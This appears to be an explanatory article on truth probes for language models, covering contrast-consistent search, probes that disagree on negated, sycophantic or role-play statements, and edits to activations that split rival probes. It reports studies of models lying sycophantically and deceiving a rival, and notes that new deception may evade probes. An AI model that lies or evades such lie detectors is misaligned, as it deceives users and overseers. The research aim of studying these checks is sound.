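# Searching activation space versus input space to find where truth probes diverge

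## What are truth probes, and why look for cases where they disagree?

A truth probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal state while the model processes a statement, and predicts whether the statement is true. Language models produce false text partly because they imitate common misconceptions, and partly because training can reward answers that people like over correct ones. If a model internally computes whether a statement is true, a probe might detect this even when the text the model generates is false. As a practical application, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts to flag statements that a model has grounds to believe are false.

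Two probes can agree on every labelled statement and still respond to different things. One might respond to truth and the other to what most people would say is true. Both would label "Paris is in France" as true, so telling them apart requires finding a case where they disagree and then checking which one is right.

### From text to a score

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for every token position, drawing on other positions too, and adds it to the vector already there. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. An *activation* is the vector that the model computes at one layer and one token position. It contains 1,024 numbers in UnifiedQA and 4,096 in GPT-J, the two models that *What Discovering Latent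 Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) examined. Probes usually read the activation at the last token of the statement, as in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), because in a model that reads from left to right, only that position can draw on the whole statement.

The standard probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the activation h by a weight, adds the products, and adds a constant:

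z(h) = w·h + b

A positive score means "true" and a negative one means "false". To get a probability, the probe applies the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose activations had only three numbers, with w = (0.8, 0.3, −1) and b = −0.2. For the activation (2, −1, 0.5), the score is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the probe's probability that the statement is true is σ(0.6) ≈ 0.65.

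The weights normally come from labelled examples. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) fitted probes to the model Llama 3.3 70B using 800 true and 800 false statements. Logistic regression adjusts w and b until the true statements score high and the false ones low. Any other property that separates the two sets in the same way would fit the labels equally well. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track coherence, or how likely a statement is to appear, although such probes carry over fairly well to other kinds of statements.

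*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) uses a toy setting to offer one explanation for why a language model might develop a truth direction. Each subject has one correct attribute, and each training text contains two subject-attribute pairs that tend to be both true or both false, just as a careless speaker who makes one false claim is likely to make another. A model that computes early on whether the text is accurate can better predict the second attribute, so ordinary training favours computing that bit and passing it forward. A linear separation of true from false appears in the toy setting, as it does in large models. However, the model predicts better here by estimating whether the speaker is reliable, which is slightly different from having a belief about the world.

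### Finding a probe without labels

A truth probe would be most useful on questions that people cannot answer, but those questions have no labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that does not need labels. It relies on the logical fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

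Take a yes-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write it out twice, once answered "Yes" (call this text x+) and once answered "No" (x−). The two texts form a contrast pair. Run the model on both and record the activations. They differ in one trivial way, because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", so subtract from every "Yes" activation the average of all the "Yes" activations, and treat the "No" activations likewise. Then look for the linear probe that, averaged over all pairs, makes this loss as small as possible:

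(p(x+) − (1 − p(x−)))² + min(p(x+), p(x−))²

Here p(x) is the probability of truth that the probe assigns to text x. The left-hand term penalizes inconsistency, since the two probabilities should add up to 1. A probe could be consistent by outputting 0.5 for everything, so the right-hand term penalizes low confidence and is smallest when one of the two probabilities is close to 0. The right-hand term isn't enough by itself, because a probe that always outputs 0 would minimize it. With p(x+) = 0.9 and p(x−) = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. A probe that outputs 0.5 for both has a loss of 0.25. The best constant output is 0.4, which gives a loss of 0.2. Roger found that trained CCS probes sometimes had a higher loss than this on questions outside their training set, even while they classified most of them correctly.

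The CCS loss uses no labels, and a probe with every answer reversed fits it equally well. Burns and colleagues chose between the two readings by taking whichever scored better on the test data. Roger showed that this choice also helps untrained probes with random weights reach 75% on some easy datasets. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly, with a correction for any leaning towards one answer, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. In a test meant to mislead UnifiedQA, Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. The model's direct accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the output, so the prefix may simply have confused the model, rather than causing its output to conceal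 something the probe found.

However, many features besides truth are also consistent. What most people would say is one, since people who affirm that cats are mammals deny that they are not. The opinions of Aristotle or of a political party are others. Logic alone therefore doesn't determine which of these features CCS finds. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested the terms of the loss separately on Llama 2 7B. On film reviews, the full loss gave 87% accuracy, the confidence term alone 81%, and the consistency term alone only 60%. Their explanation is that a probe of fixed length can best push probabilities towards 0 and 1 by pointing along a direction in which the activations vary a great deal. CCS therefore tends to find the most prominent feature in the data, which may or may not be truth.

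### A few candidates, or a great many?

In 2022, Collin Burns argued that the problem of several truth-like features was manageable. He thought a model would consistently compute only a few of them, because most are useless for most text. On a random question, it may help the model to work out whether an answer is true and whether a person would think so, but it will seldom help to work out whether Bill Gates would think so unless the prompt mentions him. If Burns is right, one can list the candidates by repeatedly searching for a feature that does not correlate with those already found. He expected the model's own belief to be on the list.

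We can measure the remaining choice in bits, where each bit of information halves the number of candidates. Burns usually imagined that 1 to 3 bits would remain, or two to eight candidates, and thought that even 10 bits, or 1,024 candidates, would probably not make much difference.

Burns also suggested a way to choose without labels. If the list contains two features, one for what a human would say and one for what the model itself believes, they should differ on a question so hard that only a superhuman model could answer it. The human feature should give a probability near 50/50, because a person would not know the answer, while the model's should strongly favor one answer. He acknowledged that a third possible feature, for what a misaligned AI would say, would be harder to separate, because a capable misaligned system would also know the answer and the 50/50 test would not rule it out.

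Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, disputed the premise that few features have the right structure. Let g be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Suppose a probe outputs g on the "Yes" text and 1 − g on the "No" text. The consistency term is then (g − (1 − (1 − g)))², which is 0. The confidence term is the square of the smaller of g and 1 − g, which is also 0. The probe therefore reaches the lowest possible loss, even though its answers reproduce an arbitrary rule. They also proved that reversing any existing probe's outputs on any chosen set of pairs leaves a symmetrical version of the loss unchanged.

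The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that they can be linear or that training would find them. Presumably no model has a direction that encodes whether a question has an even number of letters. So the proofs establish that the loss alone does not single out truth, but they don't establish how many rival features a real model contains.

In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and appended "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The label-free methods' accuracy on the sentiment of the reviews dropped to chance, and many of the CCS runs identified the irrelevant word perfectly. In a more natural version, a character named Alice answers questions correctly, except those about companies, which she always answers wrongly because she dislikes capitalism. On texts about companies, almost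 half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, predicted Alice's answer.

These results only partly refute Burns's claim, because it concerned features that a model computes consistently, whatever the prompt, and Alice was in the prompt. The more important disagreement is about what models compute when nobody has planted a character. Farquhar and colleagues argue that representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people helps a model predict text from the internet. That seems plausible, but it doesn't establish how many such features models compute.

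Later evidence tends to support them. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on political statements from a fact-checking site, with no character inserted. Even when the prompt asked for factual correctness, nearly every method that worked without labels for the task sorted the statements more by political leaning than by correctness. They also mixed worked arithmetic problems with political value judgements, which have no correct answer, and found the methods about as confident on both. This is indirect evidence against Burns's 50/50 test, because a value judgement is different from a factual question that humans can't answer. The CCS loss also gives a reason to doubt the test. It is 0.25 for a 50/50 answer and zero for a confident one, so training discourages the uncertainty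 that the test looks for.

Roger tried to count the directions that work as truth probes by running CCS for twenty rounds, each time forbidding the directions it had already found. Accuracy barely fell. On UnifiedQA, it went from 92% to 91% after he removed the first direction. Since combinations of these directions often make good probes too, he concluded that picking out the right one would take at least 20 bits, enough to distinguish about a million candidates.

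Burns replied that twenty directions need not be twenty different features. If true and false statements form two well-separated clusters in a space with thousands of dimensions, many planes fit between them, and all of them sort the statements the same way. He also pointed to Roger's finding that no linear probe did better than about chance after a single direction was removed, the line from the average false activation to the average true one. Burns read this as a hint that there is functionally one truth feature. The hint is weak, because a commenter on Roger's post built artificial data with two separate dimensions that each predicted the label, and the same operation ruined every linear classifier on that data too.

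Burns's main point survives, and it says what to count. Two probes with different weights are interesting only if they answer differently somewhere.

### Where to look for a disagreement

*Rival probes* are truth probes that agree on the available labelled data but may track different properties. A *split* is a text or an activation on which two rival probes give opposite answers. Let probe A be the three-number probe from above, and let probe B have weights (0, −1, 0) and b = 0.

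| Activation | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|
| (2, −1, 0.5), labelled true | 0.6, true | 1, true |
| (−1, 1, 0.5), labelled false | −1.2, false | −1, false |
| (1, 1, 0), no label | 0.9, true | −1, false |

We can't use the labelled rows to choose between A and B. The last row is a split, so we could use it to choose if we had a *trusted label* for it, meaning a true-or-false judgement from a source we have reason to rely on. Each trusted label on a split that divides the remaining candidates in half gives one bit of information, so ten such labels would reduce Burns's 1,024 candidates to one.

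We can search for disagreements between probes in activation space or in input space. If we picture the activations at one layer as points on a plane, the model turns each prompt into one point, and each probe is a straight line with "true" on one side and "false" on the other. The lines for probes A and B both separate the labelled true points from the false ones, but they run at different angles, so the probes disagree about any point that lies on the "true" side of one line and the "false" side of the other.

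An *activation-space search* edits an activation directly to move it into the region where the probes disagree. Starting from (2, −1, 0.5), it can raise the middle number from −1 to 0.5, which raises A's score to 1.05 and lowers B's to −0.5. An *input-space search* changes the tokens of the prompt, runs the model to get a new activation, checks where it lands, and tries again. Every disagreement found this way comes with a text that a person can read. An activation edited directly has no such text, and it may be one that no prompt would produce.

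No published study appears to have run both searches on the same truth probes, so much of the evidence on how the searches compare comes from work on three related methods. Steering adds a chosen vector to a model's activations while it runs. Latent adversarial training trains a model to behave well under worst-case small changes to its activations. Feature visualization looks for the inputs that most strongly activate a chosen part of a network.

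## Do truth probes already disagree on ordinary text?

The easiest way to look for a split requires no search over activations or inputs. We can train a probe on one kind of statement, run it on another kind, and see whether it still separates true from false. If it fails where a second probe succeeds, and the two agreed on the original statements, then the new statements contain splits. Each of these splits occurs at a *reachable state*, meaning an activation that some sequence of tokens produces in the unedited model, because we got the activation by running the model on a statement.

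Researchers have run many tests of this kind, usually to find out whether a model has one truth direction or several. In some of them the probe reverses nearly all its answers.

### Scoring a probe on unfamiliar statements

Most of these studies report AUROC, the "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It equals the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score from the probe than a randomly chosen false one. Suppose a probe gives two true statements the scores 2 and 0.5, and two false statements the scores 1 and −1. The true statement scores higher in three of the four possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random scores give about 0.5.

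An AUROC well below 0.5 is more informative than one at 0.5. With 240 true and 240 false statements, random scores would give an AUROC between about 0.45 and 0.55 in 95% of tests, so chance can't explain a result of 0.1. The probe must be responding to something negatively correlated with truth. Flipping the sign of its weights would raise the AUROC to 0.9.

AUROC depends only on the ranking of the scores, so the probe's constant b has no effect on it. A probe can have an AUROC of 1 and still classify every statement as true, if all its scores are positive. If a probe has an AUROC of 0, every false statement scores above every true one, so for any b the probe misclassifies all the true statements or all the false ones. When half the statements are true, it therefore disagrees with a perfectly accurate probe on at least half of the statements.

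### The word "not"

The clearest reversal involves negation. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 1,594 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onwards, the probes separated true from false almost perfectly on new plain statements. But on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 ranked nearly all false statements above true ones (AUROC close to 0). In the middle layers, probes trained only on plain statements also separated true from false well on negated ones.

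A probe would behave like this if it tracked whether the city and the country belong together:

| Statement | Is it true? | Is the city in the country named? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Australia | No | No |
| Paris is not in Australia | Yes | No |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes |

The two columns match on plain statements and are opposite on negated ones. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation in the activations lies along a direction that flips with the word "not" and how much lies along one that tracks truth either way. At layer 7, the direction that flips accounts for about 38% and the other for about 10%. Each accounts for about 33% at layer 12, and by layer 16 the direction that tracks truth either way accounts for more. The model seems to match the city to the country first and process the "not" several layers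 later.

These splits are easy to use. A probe from layer 7 and one from the middle layers agree on plain statements about cities but disagree on negated ones, and anyone can check which probe is right in an atlas.

Larger models did better on this test in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, which trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. It counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low bar. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama 2 7B, and succeeded on four for Llama 3.1 8B and on all six for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The paper concludes that more capable models represent truth more consistently. That may be right, but the choice of layer could explain some of the failures. The probes for Llama 3.1 8B read layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong in the Instruct version. Probes on a later layer might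 have succeeded on more topics.

A reversal can also come from the wording of the statements alone. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained classifiers only on counts of short sequences of letters and words. These classifiers were right 97% to 99% of the time on datasets of statements that one number is larger or smaller than another. A rule such as "if the first number is big, the statement is true" works fairly well for "larger than" and would fail just as regularly for "smaller than". So before we treat a reversal as evidence about how a model represents truth, we should check whether a text-only classifier would reverse too.

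*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that negation and switching to a different text collection damage probes on medical questions, while a change of register, such as more or less formal wording, does little harm. Poulis and colleagues kept the facts the same but put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and the cue "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, probes trained on the new prompts pointed in almost unrelated directions to probes trained on the original ones, and at some layers the original probes did much worse on the new prompts.

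### Flattery and role-play

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of statements on Llama 3.3 70B, covering five types of truth: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level"), logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. Probes had an AUROC above 0.95 on the type they were trained on and also did well on the other types. For example, a probe trained on definitions reached 0.99 on empirical facts.

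The same probes did badly on sycophantic lying, where a model goes along with a user against its own view. To build this dataset, Ying and colleagues recorded the model's answers to multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, then asked again with a biography of an invented expert who favoured a particular answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, which happened 8.5% of the time, they counted the new answer as a lie. They paired each lie with a case where the expert favoured the model's original answer. The model agrees with the expert in both cases, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting agreement.

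Probes trained on the five plain types had an AUROC of only about 0.55 here. They may miss this kind of lie, or the expert may have persuaded the model, in which case it wasn't lying. Deferring to a Stanford physicist on a physics question is reasonable. Ying and colleagues got similar results when they kept only the cases where the model had been confident at first, or only those where it had been right at first. This makes persuasion less likely but doesn't rule it out.

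They also found that the problem gets worse with post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into a chat assistant. Probes trained on four of the plain types reached 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the 70B model before post-training and 0.62 in the chat version. The size of the difference between two probes can therefore change from one version of a model to another.

In another dataset, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and a true or false statement followed. Ying and colleagues labelled these statements by what the user had asked for, so a true statement counted as a lie and a false one as honest. Probes trained on plain statements again had an AUROC of about 0.55. A probe trained on this dataset and tested on the five plain types had an AUROC of about 0.28.

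The labels account for much of the apparent reversal in the 0.28 figure. If the activations encode literal truth the same way with and without the role-play, a probe trained on labels that call true statements lies would learn the truth direction backwards and have an AUROC near 0 on plain statements. If the probe instead detects whether the text meets the user's request, it would score near 1, because the prompt for most of the plain statements asks for a fact. The 0.28 and the 0.55 in the other direction both fall between these values, so neither explanation fits.

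This case also shows that a trusted label doesn't always settle a disagreement between probes. We know that Paris is in France, but whether a probe should call "Paris is in France" honest when the user has asked for a lie depends on what we want the probe to detect.

### One truth direction or many?

Some researchers have concluded from the disagreements above that models have no general truth direction. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes on seven datasets of general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics, and found that most of the probes transferred poorly. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), however, found that probes trained on short factual statements transferred to compound statements, exam questions, trivia and summaries.

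Much of this conflict comes from differences in the probes' training data. Azizian and colleagues had models answer questions, used another language model to judge each answer against a reference, and trained probes to predict the verdict. When a model answers wrongly, it often doesn't know the answer, so these probes may be detecting something like confidence. There is no strong reason to expect a half-remembered name and a slip in a long calculation to leave similar signs in the activations. The probes in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* were instead trained on statements the model hadn't written, about simple facts it probably knew.

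The two papers also used different standards. Azizian and colleagues compared each transferred probe with a probe trained on the target dataset, while the other paper mostly tested whether the AUROC was above 0.5. A transferred probe with an AUROC of 0.7 would be a success by the second standard but disappointing by the first.

Both papers used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and their results on it are closer than the titles suggest. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* sampled answers from Llama 3.1 8B, of which 55% were correct, and kept the 80% that its probe accepted. Of those, 64% were correct. This means only about a fifth of the rejected answers were correct, so the probe had learned something that transfers, but it also accepted nearly two-thirds of the wrong answers. Azizian and colleagues found that probes transferred well among TriviaQA and two other sets of factual questions,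 while the biology and mathematics sets were isolated.

The word "orthogonal" is also too strong. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two probes' weight vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Azizian and colleagues call a pair nearly orthogonal if the value is below 0.5, an angle of more than 60 degrees. But the activations in their main model have 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions in such a space typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. A pair at 0.4 would be much more closely aligned than two random directions.

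In any case, the angle between two probes is a poor guide to whether they disagree. Take activations with two numbers, and suppose the second number is always 0. Probes with weights (1, 5) and (1, −5) have a cosine of −0.92, so they point in nearly opposite directions, yet they give identical scores to every activation. Real activations are a milder version of this. Ying and colleagues estimate that theirs vary appreciably along fewer than 100 directions, out of 8,192. They therefore weight the comparison by how the test activations actually vary:

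similarity = (w_A · Σw_B) / √((w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B))

Here w_A and w_B are the two probes' weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations, so the fraction is the correlation between the probes' scores on the test statements. This correlation explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The result is not very surprising, since a probe whose scores closely follow those of an accurate probe will also be accurate, but it is a good reason to compare probes by their scores rather than their angles.

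In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and tested them on HaluEval, a set of correct and made-up answers. The AUROC was between 0.18 and 0.47, although a probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99. Cho and colleagues note that the two probe directions are nearly orthogonal, with an absolute cosine of 0.08. Orthogonality can't fully explain the result, because a probe whose scores were unrelated to the accurate probe's would have an AUROC of about 0.5. An AUROC of 0.18 means that the two probes tend to rank answers in opposite orders on this data, which the ordinary cosine doesn't show.

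Training on several datasets at once often helps. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets. When Cho and colleagues trained on several datasets and tested on one they had left out, the average rose to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models but barely changed for the GPT-2 models. Azizian and colleagues did the same with six training datasets and still saw large drops. The probes of Cho and colleagues read answers supplied to the model rather than answers it had generated, which again suggests that predicting a model's own mistakes is a different and harder problem. However, the two studies also used different layers and datasets, so the comparison isn't clean.

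The best evidence that truth probes detect something general is that they transfer between datasets in cases where wording can't explain it. Garg trained a text-only classifier on the two sets of number comparisons and tested it on statements about Spanish-English translations. It was right 49% of the time, no better than guessing, while published probes that read activations were right 97% of the time on the same transfer.

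Ying and colleagues propose that models contain truth directions of every degree of generality, from those shared by all types of statement to those specific to one. They trained a probe on all their datasets together, and it did about as well on each as the best individual probe. After removing the shared directions, they still found others that worked on one dataset and were close to chance on the rest. Their proposal fits the evidence better than either extreme, but it is hard to refute because almost any pattern of transfer would be compatible with some mix of general and specific directions. If they are right, a probe trained on one dataset can pick up a blend of both kinds, and we can't tell the proportions from its score on that dataset.

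### Differences that nobody thought to test

Using a split from an existing dataset takes almost no work, and the split usually comes with trusted labels. A few hundred negated sentences are enough to reject the early-layer probes. But not every failed transfer is useful. Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on statements about two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. Even a probe trained on the longer lists reached only 0.82, so the model may not have a clear answer for either probe to read.

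The larger limitation is that somebody has to suspect a difference before building a dataset to expose it. Researchers tested negation because they thought a probe might ignore the word "not", and they tested flattery because chat models are known for it. If two probes differ only over something no dataset varies, they will agree on every dataset. Training on all the known cases doesn't solve this, and Ying and colleagues warn that new types of deception may get past even a broadly trained probe.

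A probe for what humans believe, the rival that worries people most, is especially hard to distinguish from a truth probe this way. The two differ only where humans are wrong, and labels written by humans can contain the same errors. TruthfulQA avoids this problem for misconceptions that experts have already corrected, but no one can label errors that everyone still makes.

You can find where two probes disagree by comparing their outputs, without any labels. A computer can therefore search for disagreements without anyone guessing in advance what the probes disagree about.

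## How does editing activations directly split two probes?

An activation-space search is simplest when both probes are linear and read the layer we edit, because a formula gives the best change. If we edit an earlier layer, the model processes the change before the probes read it, so we need a step-by-step search.

### The best edit for two linear probes

Call the probes A and B, with weights w_A and w_B, and let δ be the vector we add to the activation. A's score changes by w_A·δ and B's by w_B·δ, whatever the activation was. The gap between their scores therefore changes by

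(w_A − w_B)·δ

A longer edit can always widen the gap further, so we need a limit. Let ‖δ‖ be the length of δ (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers), and require it to be at most ε. For vectors of fixed length, this kind of product is largest when they point the same way, so the best edit is

δ = ε(w_A − w_B)/‖w_A − w_B‖

Editing activations directly widens the gap between the two probes' scores by ε‖w_A − w_B‖. *CoRect* (2026) uses the same argument to find the best edit for raising a model's score for a chosen next token.

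The three-number probes from earlier have weights (0.8, 0.3, −1) for A and (0, −1, 0) for B. The difference between them, A minus B, is (0.8, 1.3, −1), with length 1.82. At the activation (2, −1, 0.5), A scores 0.6 and B scores 1. An edit of length 1 in that direction moves A to 1.71 and B to 0.29. A's score minus B's has risen by 1.82, as the formula predicts, but both probes still answer "true". An edit of length 1.5 moves A to 2.27 and B to −0.07, so the probes split.

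So the edit that widens the gap fastest isn't always the shortest way to a split. Here, raising only the middle number by slightly more than 1 would push B's score below zero and raise A's to 0.9. The formula's edit needs a length of 1.4 because part of it goes toward raising A's score, which was already positive.

The formula can fail completely if the weight vectors have different lengths. With weights (3, 0) for A and (1, 1) for B, the edit raises both scores, so it never splits two probes that both start at "true". Multiplying a probe's weights and constant by the same positive number doesn't change its answers, so we can avoid this by first scaling each probe so that its weight vector has length 1. The edit then lowers B's score by exactly as much as it raises A's. Each score also becomes a distance, so a score of +2 means that the activation lies 2 units from the probe's boundary, on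 the "true" side.

### How far the activation has to move

Suppose both weight vectors have length 1 and both probes give a score of +2. We want to keep A at +2 and push B down to −2, so that the probes disagree as firmly as they agreed before. Let c be the cosine between the weight vectors. If c is positive, moving straight against w_B lowers A's score too. To prevent this, remove from w_B the part that points along w_A:

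u = w_B − c·w_A

Moving along u leaves A's score alone, because w_A·u = c − c = 0. It does change B's score, because w_B·u = 1 − c². The edit −4u/(1 − c²) therefore lowers B's score by exactly 4. Since u has length √(1 − c²), the length of the edit is

4/√(1 − c²)

No shorter edit reaches both targets. Any movement at right angles to both weight vectors would add length without changing either score.

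For example, let w_A = (1, 0) and w_B = (0.8, 0.6), which gives c = 0.8. Both probes give the activation (2, 0.67) a score of 2. If we lower its second number by 6.67, to −6, A's score stays at 2 and B's drops to 1.6 − 3.6 = −2.

Whether 6.67 is a large distance depends on how far apart *natural states* are, meaning the activations that ordinary text produces. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) found that, for short samples of web text at layer 1 of GPT-2 small, an early language model, two natural states were about 40 apart on average and a typical activation had a length of about 56.

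| Cosine between the probes | Length of the edit | Share of the distance between two natural states |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 6.67 | 17% |
| 0.99 | 28.4 | 71% |

On this scale, making two nearly parallel probes disagree firmly takes an edit that covers most of the distance between two unrelated texts. Making them barely disagree takes a much smaller edit. If we move directly against w_B by slightly more than 2, B's score drops just below zero and A's falls to about 2 − 2c, which is still positive for any c below 1. But at c = 0.99, A's score is near 0.02, so both probes are almost undecided. A search that requires only opposite answers will tend to return weak cases like this one, so it's better to also require each score to be some minimum distance from zero.

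Published cosines suggest that many real pairs of probes are far from parallel. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026), models play a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, which they should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. One probe for the bit was trained only on ally prompts, and another on both ally and rival prompts. In four models trained on this game, the two probes had cosines of 0.53 to 0.59 at the final layer, which gives edit lengths of 4.7 to 5.0. The probes already disagree on unedited rival prompts. In Gemma 2 9B, the probe trained only on ally prompts ranked the rival prompts almost perfectly backwards, with an AUROC of 0.006, while the other probe reached 1.

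Azizian and colleagues trained probes on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and NQ. The probes had a cosine above 0.7, which means a length of at least 5.6. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained with differently worded instructions were nearly parallel, with high cosines between them.

### The scale of the activations

The scores of +2 and −2 in the example are invented, and the lengths of the edits grow in proportion to them. Going from +20 to −20 would require edits ten times as long. Realistic scores depend on the scale of the activations, which differs greatly between models. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) gives an average activation length of about 50 for a Qwen model at layer 10, and *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) gives about 62,000 for a fine-tuned version of Gemma 3.

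The scale also varies within a single model. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) found that the average length grew 8.8-fold over the five layers it measured in a Llama model. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.2 3B, the activation at the first token position is about 14 times as long as typical activations at later positions. We therefore can't apply the figure of 40 to another model or layer.

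Researchers often state the size of an edit as a fraction of the activation's length. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tests fractions from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the edits in *Rule vs. Consequence* were 9% to 14% of the average activation length.

Even a small edit can be large compared with natural variation if it points in a direction in which natural states hardly vary. In the activations that Ying and colleagues studied, most directions are like this. The earlier probes with weights (1, 5) and (1, −5) agreed on every natural activation only because the second number was always 0. If we start at (1, 0) and raise that number to 0.3, the scores change from 1 for both probes to 2.5 and −0.5.

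We can allow for this by measuring the edit in standard deviations of the natural states. The best direction is then Σ(w_A − w_B), where Σ is again the covariance matrix. An edit of size ε widens the gap by ε times the gap's standard deviation on natural text. For the two probes above, that standard deviation is zero, so the search correctly finds no edit that widens the gap.

### Every pattern of answers exists somewhere

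The argument extends to any number of probes. Stack the weights of k probes as the rows of a matrix W, and their constants as a vector b. The probes are *linearly independent* if no row is a weighted sum of the others. In that case the equation

Wh + b = t

has a solution h for any list t of target scores. If the current scores are z, the shortest edit that reaches the targets is

δ = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹(t − z)

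where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged. Since we can choose the sign of each target freely, each of the 2^k patterns of "true" and "false" occurs somewhere in activation space.

In Roger's twenty rounds of CCS, each round excluded the earlier directions, so the twenty probes are linearly independent. Every one of the 1,048,576 possible patterns of answers therefore occurs somewhere in activation space. This would be true even if, as Burns suggested, all twenty probes track one feature, so the existence of a point where two probes disagree is little evidence that they track different features.

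Linear independence is also very easy to achieve. Activations with 4,096 entries allow 4,096 linearly independent probes, and two training runs will almost never produce exactly parallel weights. Even a truth probe and a probe with random weights will split somewhere. The proof uses only the probes' weights and constants, so if we kept the probes but replaced the model with an untrained one whose activations had the same number of entries, the splits would be in exactly the same places. The existence of a split in activation space therefore isn't evidence about whether the model represents two different properties.

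### Editing an earlier layer

If we edit one layer and the probes read a later one, for example editing layer 10 and reading layer 20, the probes score F(h + δ) instead of h + δ, where F is everything the model computes between the two layers. Because F isn't linear, the best edit depends on the starting text and the size limit, and there is no general formula for it.

Researchers instead use *projected gradient ascent*, which improves the edit in small steps. It needs a quantity to increase. The smaller of A's score and minus B's score works well, because it is positive only when A answers "true" and B answers "false". The search then goes as follows:

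1. Run the model on a text and record the activation h at the layer to be edited. Set δ to a small random vector.
2. Run the later layers on h + δ as far as the probes, and compute the quantity.
3. Work backwards through those layers to find the gradient g, the direction of change in δ that raises the quantity fastest.
4. Take a step of size η in that direction, replacing δ with δ + ηg/‖g‖.
5. If δ is now longer than ε, shrink it to length ε. This is the projection.
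6. Repeat from step 2 until the probes split or the steps run out. Then try again with other random starts, and with A and B exchanged.

If the probes read the edited layer itself and the search optimizes the gap in their scores, the gradient is always w_A − w_B, and the search gives the same result as the earlier formula. If there are layers between the edit and the probes, the gradient is Jᵀ(w_A − w_B), where J is the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how small changes at the edited layer alter the later one. *CoRect* assumes that J is close to the identity matrix, so that small changes pass through the layers nearly unchanged and it can still use a formula.

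*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) used projected gradient ascent to find activation edits that make a model's output worse, then trained the model to withstand them. It also clipped every number in the edited activation to the range that number had in unedited activations. This prevents extreme values but not unusual combinations. If two numbers always rise and fall together, an edit can still raise one and lower the other while both stay within range.

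The search can be short and can cover more than one layer. *Learning to Perturb Hidden Representations for Generalizable Deep Learning* (2026) found that three steps were enough for its training method. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) usually got better results by editing several layers at once, with a separate limit for each layer.

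The token position matters too. If we edit the activation at "Paris" and the probes read the last token of the statement, only attention, the part of a layer that moves information between positions, can carry the change to that token. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) left locations after the last attention step of a four-layer model out of its search because edits there had a gradient of exactly zero with respect to later tokens.

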